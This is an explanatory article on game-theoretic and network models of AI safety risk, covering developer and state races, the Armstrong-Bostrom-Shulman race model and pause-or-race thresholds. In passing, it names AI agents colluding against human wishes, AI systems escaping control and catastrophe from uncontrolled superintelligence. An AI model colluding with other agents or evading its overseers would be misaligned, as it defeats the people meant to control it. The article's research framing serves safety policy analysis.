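# Game-theoretic and network models of AI safety risks

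## Games, populations and networks

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AI safety researchers use it because many of the risks that concern them arise from interactions between companies or machines. For example, a developer that would prefer to test a system for another six months may release it early because a competitor is close behind. Network models, which describe who interacts with whom, are useful when there are many actors and each interacts with only a few others.

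Much of this work concerns rivalry between developers, whether companies or states. In this literature, a race is a contest in which developers gain by reaching an AI capability first and can go faster by accepting more risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how one company can move ahead of its competitors by spending less on safety. The competitors then cut their own safety spending to keep up, and all of them end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products.

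In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing the most powerful AI systems only as fast as safety advances. The heads of several competing firms soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down together without a government making them.

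Other researchers study how AI agents behave in groups. Agents are AI systems that act over several steps, often using tools and interacting with other agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals end up with a result they could have improved on together) and collusion (agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete). They argue that developers who test their systems one at a time will miss such failures. In one demonstration, they trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2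 of 40 for models without this training.

### Three games between two developers

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of action; in a game played only once, this is a single choice. A payoff is a number that is higher when the player likes the result more. It can represent profit, but it can also include a developer's concern for the public.

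Two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful (testing thoroughly before release) and being fast, without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, A picks the row, B picks the column, and each cell gives A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 5 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for going fast. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff given what the other does, so A's best response is to go fast in both cases. This makes going fast a dominant strategy, meaning that it does better than every alternative whatever the other player does. B's payoffs are the same, so both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

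This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied a game of this form in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, though an equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Both developers choosing speed is the only equilibrium in this game, because from any other cell at least one developer does better by switching to speed.

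Now suppose the two developers are deciding whether to adopt a demanding safety standard. Both benefit greatly if both adopt it, but a developer that adopts it alone only loses by doing so. A developer that ignores the standard earns a modest return whatever the other does.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is the stag hunt, also called the trust or assurance game, after a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Neither developer has a dominant strategy. Care is the best response to care and speed is the best response to speed, so both-careful and both-fast are each a Nash equilibrium, and both players prefer the first. What can keep them from it is doubt. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from care and a certain 3 from speed, so care pays only when *p* is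 above three quarters. A developer with no idea what its rival will do, and who therefore treats the two choices as equally likely, goes fast. (At exactly three quarters A is indifferent. If each developer chooses at random and is careful with that probability, this is a further equilibrium, a "mixed" one.)

The third game adds a catastrophe, these models' general term for the bad outcome, such as losing control of an AI system. In this game, it happens if both developers go fast, and it harms both.

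| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | −5, −5 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A developer does best to be fast against a careful rival, and to be careful and come second against a fast one. The game has two equilibria in which one developer is fast and the other gives way, and each developer would like to be the fast one. The danger is that both therefore have a reason to look as if they will not give way. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each is careful with probability 6/7, so both go fast in about 2 percent of games (1 in 49). If the loss from a catastrophe is 50 instead of 5, each goes fast with probability 1/52, and the joint disaster becomes far rarer. A worse catastrophe therefore makes these players more cautious,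 provided that they know how bad it is and bear the loss themselves.

The three games differ only slightly in their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by beating a careful rival than when both are careful, and better when both go fast than when it alone is careful. Reversing the first comparison gives a stag hunt, and reversing the second gives chicken. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four closely match the cells of the table: a large gain when both cooperate, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the other's restraint, and a large shared loss when neither cooperates. The fifth is trust, which is the *p* of the stag hunt. By "cooperate" they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so cooperating companies can still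 compete as hard as they like on research.

### Repetition and retaliation

Developers release one system after another, so a company that cheats this year will face the same rivals next year. In a repeated game, a player can base its choice on what the others did before, giving them something to lose by going fast.

The harshest plan of this kind is the grim trigger: be careful as long as everyone has been careful, and after a single lapse go fast forever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides, apply it to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the first table above. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies payoffs for each round that it has to wait. It can equally stand for the probability that there will be another round at all. If both developers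 follow the grim trigger, each earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A developer that breaks ranks earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Care is at least as good as going fast when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected length needs to be only two rounds or more. The threat is also believable, because once both have gone fast, neither gains by being careful alone.

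The threshold rises with the prize for going fast. It equals the one-time gain from going fast (5 − 3) divided by the gap between the prize and the punishment (5 − 1), so raising the prize from 5 to 41 raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.95. This matters for AI because some people expect the first developer of a very advanced system to gain an overwhelming lead. Askell and colleagues note that if progress is very rapid, development may be closer to a one-shot game than to a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

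Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Going fast in every round is still an equilibrium, as are many mixtures of care and speed. If both players know which round is the last, the theory predicts that they will go fast in every round. Nobody can punish a lapse in the final round, so both go fast then. That removes the threat of punishment from the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of fixed length play much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. It takes this as a sign that some of the theory's assumptions about rationality are unrealistic.

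Mistakes are another difficulty. Under the strategy tit for tat, a player starts out careful and then copies the other's previous move. If two such players occasionally slip, one error sets off a long string of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls to the mean of the four numbers in the table, 2.25 instead of 3. This happens however rare the slips are. More forgiving strategies do better when errors are few, but players who forgive too much can be exploited. Monitoring, meaning any way for one party to learn whether another is keeping to its restraint, is therefore important for developers, who can easily misread what is going on inside a rival's laboratory.

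### Hazard, imitation and links

In a race that lasts for years, the catastrophe can come at any time, so modellers describe the risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 11 percent within a year and about 70 percent within ten. When the hazard λ changes over time, the chance of surviving until time *t* is exp(−∫λ ds), where the integral adds up all the hazard from the start until *t*. Fudenberg and Koh use this formula and let λ depend on how far the most advanced developer's capability has run ahead of safety. Any constant hazard, however small, makes the catastrophe nearly certain eventually. But if the hazard is 0.12 in the first year and halves every year after that, it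 adds up to only 0.24, which gives a 21 percent chance of catastrophe over all time.

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players work out their best responses. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces it to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George R. Price on contests between animals, in which the payoff stands for fitness and successful strategies leave more offspring. When the theory is applied to companies, strategies spread because companies copy whatever has worked for others. In the simplest version, each strategy's share of the population is multiplied each round by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If 90 percent of developers are careful in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the population is large and well-mixed, meaning that every player is equally likely to meet every other, the careful ones earn 2.7 on average and the fast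 ones 4.6. After one round of copying, the fast share grows from 10 to about 16 percent, and it keeps growing until hardly anyone is careful. In the stag hunt, the result depends on the starting point: care spreads if more than three quarters of the population begin with it, and otherwise dies out. In small populations, chance also affects the result, so modellers such as Han calculate the probability that one strategy takes over from another. Many of them assume that each developer copies another with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs.

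Real developers and AI agents do not interact at random. A network is a set of players or agents, called nodes, and the links along which they interact. A node's degree is the number of links it has. If one company supplies four others that have no dealings among themselves, the supplier has degree 4 and each customer has degree 1. In a scale-free network, a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Changing only the pattern of links can change the result of a game. Suppose half of a large population is careful and half is fast, again with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone meets everyone, careful players earn 1.5 on average and fast players earn 3. If each group deals only with its own members, careful players earn 3 and fast players earn 1, so care becomes the strategy worth copying. An error or a malicious instruction can also pass along links from one AI agent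 to the next. When one agent's failure triggers the same failure in others, the result is a cascade.

### Assumptions and evidence

If developers face the payoffs in the first table and each maximizes its own payoff, it follows mathematically that both go fast. Only evidence from outside the model can show whether actual developers face such payoffs. The model does help show what evidence to look for, in particular how much a developer gains by being first. If the payoff for going fast alone fell from 5 to 2.5 and the others stayed the same, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which a developer that trusts the other to go slow has no reason to go fast itself.

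Nobody knows that number with any confidence. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction. Han similarly argues that policymakers need estimates of the danger and the gain from cutting corners, but that the data for these estimates usually do not exist early in a technology's life.

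A verbal description of a risk can fit more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match entries from a public catalogue of AI risks to six simple games. Of the 1,612 entries, the model classified 604 as involving real strategic interaction and matched these to an average of three games each. The researchers had told it to be generous, so the figure probably overstates the ambiguity. Still, a capability race, which they treat as a typical prisoner's dilemma, becomes chicken if both sides believe that racing together would be worse than losing. They also acknowledge that games between two identical players who move once leave out a good deal, including unequal power, private information and the order of moves.

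Game-theoretic models also make assumptions about the players' motives. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if they cared only about profit because this gives something like a worst case, though they do not find this assumption plausible. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven may help to make them so.

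## Cutting safety in a one-shot race

In the games above, all developers are equally capable, and each can only be careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in ability and can each choose any level of precaution. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model.

### The rules of the race

Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

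A catastrophe gives every team a payoff of 0. A success gives the winner 1 and every other team 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as the catastrophe. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans and thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That is an enmity close to 0. (Compton later agreed to go ahead if the odds were below about three in a million.)

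The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all precautions gains a team one point. If μ is 10, the teams' abilities usually differ by several points, so that one point rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the point exceeds any difference in ability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

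### What the teams know

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, a catastrophe is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so

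*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if this is more than 1.

Now let each team know its own capability *x* but nobody else's. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Safety now rises with capability, at a rate *s*′, so a team that gives up ε of safety overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *s*′) more capable. Setting gain equal to loss again gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

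*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), or 1 if this is more than 1.

Call the divisor *K*. Averaging 1 − *s* over the possible capabilities of the winner gives a catastrophe risk of 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) when μ is below *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) when it is above. (The technical report has μⁿ in place of *n*μ in the first formula, which is a misprint.)

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is Δ ahead of the second. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must set its own safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the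 chance of a catastrophe is 60 percent. With a lead of *e* or more, the leader can choose complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ is greater than *e*.

With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these risks of catastrophe, in percent:

| Teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
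|---|---|---|---|---|
| no capabilities | 25 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| only their own | 50 | 75 | 33 | 58 |
| everyone's | 52 | 75 | 30 | 54 |

In every column, the race is safest when the teams don't know their own capabilities. With *e* = 1, two such teams both choose a safety level of 0.75. Once each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so only a team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, is still as careful as before. A weak team rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own recklessness, and each bit of safety it gives up raises its small chance of winning by a large proportion. Stronger teams have to cut safety too, to stay ahead of weaker ones.

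When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the danger shifts to races in which the two best teams are close in capability. This matters most when μ is large. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is zero if teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, 1.3 percent if they know only their own, and 9.7 percent if they know both. When teams know only their own capability, a catastrophe requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. The probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ² (1/μⁿ for *n* teams). When they know both, two strong teams are also dangerous if they are close, and the probability of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

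Halving the enmity lowers every number in the table, because a team that overtakes a rival gains only *se*. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and Bova and colleagues show that a promise to give away part of the winner's profits would have the same effect. Lower enmity also reverses the order of the last two rows. The formulas support the conclusion that ignorance is safest, but whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on *e* and μ. The claim in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* that danger increases the more the teams know is therefore too broad.

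More teams mean more risk when capabilities are unknown or public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams has two opposing effects. With *e* = 1, a team of given capability takes only two fifths as much precaution against four rivals as against one. But the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two, and weak winners are more dangerous. At μ = 3 the first effect is stronger, and the risk is 50 percent with five teams and 15 percent with two. At μ = 10 the second is stronger, and the risk is 0.5 percent with five teams and 1.3 percent with two. The two risks are equal at a μ of about 7.3, where they are only 2.5 percent, so extra teams reduce risk only in races that are already fairly safe.

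### Luck and openness

In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) treat these results as a guide to policy only if they persist in more realistic models. One unrealistic feature is that the team with the highest score always wins, although research involves a good deal of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

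exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one used by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since cutting corners is pointless when it hardly changes who wins. Ignorance remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on *m*. In simulations with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. When capabilities are public, a little more luck quickly makes corner-cutting less worthwhile for close rivals, and both become much more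 careful. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states that cut safety in the hope of winning. More luck changes their behaviour more slowly and lets them win more often.

Openness therefore helps when progress is uncertain or when one state is far behind, because the leader then knows it can be careful and still expect to win. It does harm when the rivals are close and a small advantage is likely to decide the race. The harm is not always large. With the values in that simulation and no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

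Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War arms programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was far behind and built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the gap might have prevented that race. In the space race, by contrast, the two sides were close, and the public launch of the satellite Sputnik made the Americans speed up. The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All four were picked to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it, and they show more about how fast states built than about how much safety they gave up.

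These models fix in advance what each developer knows. Real developers decide what to reveal, and even a safety warning can give a rival useful information. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, competitors also learned that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger. The warning helps outsiders protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory has pulled ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they stay silent more often.

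In Ding's example, which uses invented numbers, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. If laboratories can also warn the defenders confidentially, the share falls to 8 percent, and the warnings reduce the risk of an accident by more than six times as much. Ding also finds that a laboratory whose only reward for a warning is a lower accident risk will publish only if the warning makes an accident less likely overall. Large outside rewards for publishing can lead a laboratory to publish even when the warning doesn't reduce the overall risk. Ding notes that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed a competitor's plans.

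### More than one source of danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, but the loser can also cause one if both states test dangerous systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count for up to half of total safety. This makes both states less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own restraint. In the example with two ignorant teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, the safety level under their formula falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk rises from 25 to 62.5 percent.

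In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a product, not just the winner of the race. Products with fewer restrictions are more powerful, and all the products compete for a prize or for market share. The risk of a catastrophe depends only on the least restricted product, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction. Which levels are possible depends only on the developer that cares most about winning, however much the others fear a catastrophe. If a small advantage is decisive enough, all developers drop their restrictions entirely, even when winning is worth very little to them.

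The effect of the number of competitors also changes, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins against many rivals. Polborn's formula implies that if winning is worth less to developers than avoiding the catastrophe, two rivals feel more pressure to loosen restrictions than three or more do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is usually safest with two competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk, in a model where the firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Whether more developers raise or lower the risk therefore depends on who can cause the catastrophe and on how much a small lead is worth.

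### One decision, made once

The teams also choose their precautions simultaneously and only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise in such a static race. The information that raises risk in these models concerns a rival's capability, so the results are no argument against monitoring a rival's restraint.

The effect of openness also depends on timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the project's timeline fairly accurately. The race had become more decisive, and on their account the Americans gave speed more weight relative to safety. This suggests that openness can help early in a race and do harm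 near the end, but a model with a single decision cannot show when to switch from openness to secrecy.

The teams also learn nothing about the danger. A developer that finds its system more dangerous than expected could add precautions before releasing it, but a team in this model has already made its choice. Developers can also learn from one another. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms choose when to deploy a risky AI system. The advantage of being first can make them deploy too early, as in the other models, but a firm may instead hold back and learn from what happens when its rivals deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, and a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader also holds back unless it catches up.

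### When safety helps a developer to win

The analysis so far depends on the assumption that precautions always reduce speed, represented by the minus sign in *c* − *s*. Many later models keep this assumption. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes safety as "a tax on capability".

The size of this tax makes a large difference to the risk. If complete safety sets a team back half a point instead of a whole one, that is mathematically the same as doubling μ. In the example with two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, the three risks fall from 25, 50 and 52 percent to 0, 15 and 30 percent. Safety techniques that slow teams less therefore reduce the danger even if the rivalry is just as fierce. If precautions don't slow a team at all, or increase its chance of winning, every team chooses complete safety.

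Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the size of the tax as an open question. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If performance rises by 1 percent, safety falls by about θ percent unless the developer spends more on safety. The authors argue that θ may be small or even negative when only safe products do well in the market, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. When θ is low, developers remain careful even if they are close in capability, the condition under which the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues is most dangerous. However, the tax can return when a company puts its product to wider use. A car that drives itself on city streets as well as highways is more useful but harder to make equally safe.

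The pressure to cut corners goes away only if safety helps a developer to get ahead, which it can do if customers recognise safer products and prefer them. It is not enough that unsafe products are bad for business, because Armstrong and colleagues already assume that a winner whose AI causes a catastrophe gets nothing. In a newspaper column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) describes safety as a new area of competition, and one that China's AI industry is finding harder to treat as a minor issue.

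Customers have good reason to pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. Nearly all of the benefit of that protection goes to other people, and customers can hardly judge beforehand which system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* makes a similar point about the firms: causing a catastrophe is bad for business, but everyone suffers the consequences, whichever firm is responsible. How much commercial incentives reduce the danger therefore depends on how much the two kinds of safety overlap. Developers will pay for both if the techniques that make a system reliable for its users also keep it under control. Otherwise, a company can have an excellent record with its customers and still cut the precautions that matter most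 in these models.

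## Race, pause or sabotage between states

A government that fears losing a race can try to win it, hold back and hope that its rival does the same, or stop the rival by force. The sensible choice depends on the payoffs, which researchers disagree about. Most have in mind a race between the United States and China to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at practically all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

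### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first gives a state a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate all others), that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They give racing alone a payoff of 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing to acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

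In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race too dangerous. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough to outpace every rival would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

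If these dangers make mutual restraint better than racing alone, the game is a stag hunt, or trust problem. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 1 in 9 likely to do the same.

A state that fears losing control of its own AI may still race if it doesn't trust its rival to hold back. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. If the United States cares only about survival, it will build. It would stop if it could reduce the risk from China to below 10 percent.

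A philosophy teacher works out where one game turns into the other in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let winning be worth *v*, a catastrophe cost *d*, and the present situation count as 0. A state that builds alone wins with probability 1 − *p* and causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. It prefers mutual restraint if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*, that is, if

*p* > *v*/(*v* + *d*).

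If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 50 percent for a pause to hold. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because no state loses as long as none builds.

### Four worlds

Edward Roussel and colleagues pose the same question in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but in their model one state can be ahead of the other, and a pause eventually ends with somebody winning. Four quantities describe the situation:

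- The capability gap Δ is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence *C* falls on both states, whose payoff is then −*C*. It can be far greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty σ determines how much luck affects the result. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

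Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, however, one of the two states always builds it, so σ is instead the inverse of the decisiveness *m* in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Each state either pauses, which means complete safety, or races at a safety level of 0.85. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to a pausing rival, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That probability is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale.

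Take Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 and *C* = 3. The frontrunner wins 73 percent of the time if both make the same choice, 92 percent if it alone races, and 38 percent if only the laggard races. A racing winner expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, and the state that loses to it expects −0.45. If only the laggard races, for example, the frontrunner's payoff is 0.38 × 1 − 0.62 × 0.45, or about 0.10. The frontrunner's payoff comes first in each cell:

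| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

This is a trust problem because each state does best by copying the other. The frontrunner should pause if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the laggard will, but the laggard should pause only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the frontrunner will. The laggard needs more assurance because it gains almost nothing if both pause and loses a good deal if it pauses alone.

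For each state, the appendix to the paper derives the value of *C* above which it pauses if its rival pauses, and another above which it pauses even if its rival races. Two of these four thresholds settle the outcome, because the frontrunner is always at least as ready to pause as the laggard. With *B* = 0.15/σ, the laggard joins a pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*P* − 1,

and the frontrunner pauses even against a racing laggard if

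*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

If *C* is below both thresholds, both states race. If it is above both, both pause. In between, the result depends on which threshold is lower. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 they are:

| Frontrunner's lead | Laggard's threshold | Frontrunner's threshold | If *C* is in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | trust problem |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | trust problem |
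| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | only the laggard races |

A longer lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard more tempted to race. A smaller prize or more luck lowers both thresholds. Between equal states, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

A pause fails if even one state would do better by racing while the other pauses, so both states race in more cases than the prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 2 in the example above, the frontrunner would still rather pause if the laggard did. But the laggard can get 0.34 by racing against a pausing frontrunner and only 0.27 by pausing too. The frontrunner expects the laggard to race, so it races as well.

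The model assumes that a pause always ends with a perfectly safe superintelligence, which favors pausing. Two equal states that pause each keep a 50 percent chance of winning, and at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a *C* of 1.6 is enough to sustain the pause. In the essay's formula, where a pause leaves everything as it is, the same risk requires a catastrophe 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A pause that never ended, or that ended before the safety problem was solved, would be worth less than the table suggests.

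The safety level of 0.85 sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained. If racing carried a 30 percent risk, it would also double the speed gained, and the thresholds for equal states would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.6 and 21. Raising the risk this way would make a pause easier to keep, but it would also make racing a stable outcome over a much wider range.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes founded since. These are evidence of concern, but they do not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, suggests that the US government is more concerned with winning.

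### If the rival races anyway

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate AGI development at the expense of safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but both lose *c* if either accelerates. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, and a careful country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. Against a careful rival, a country that accelerates raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, a trust problem. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a loss of 1 leads to a race and a loss of 3 makes restraint possible.

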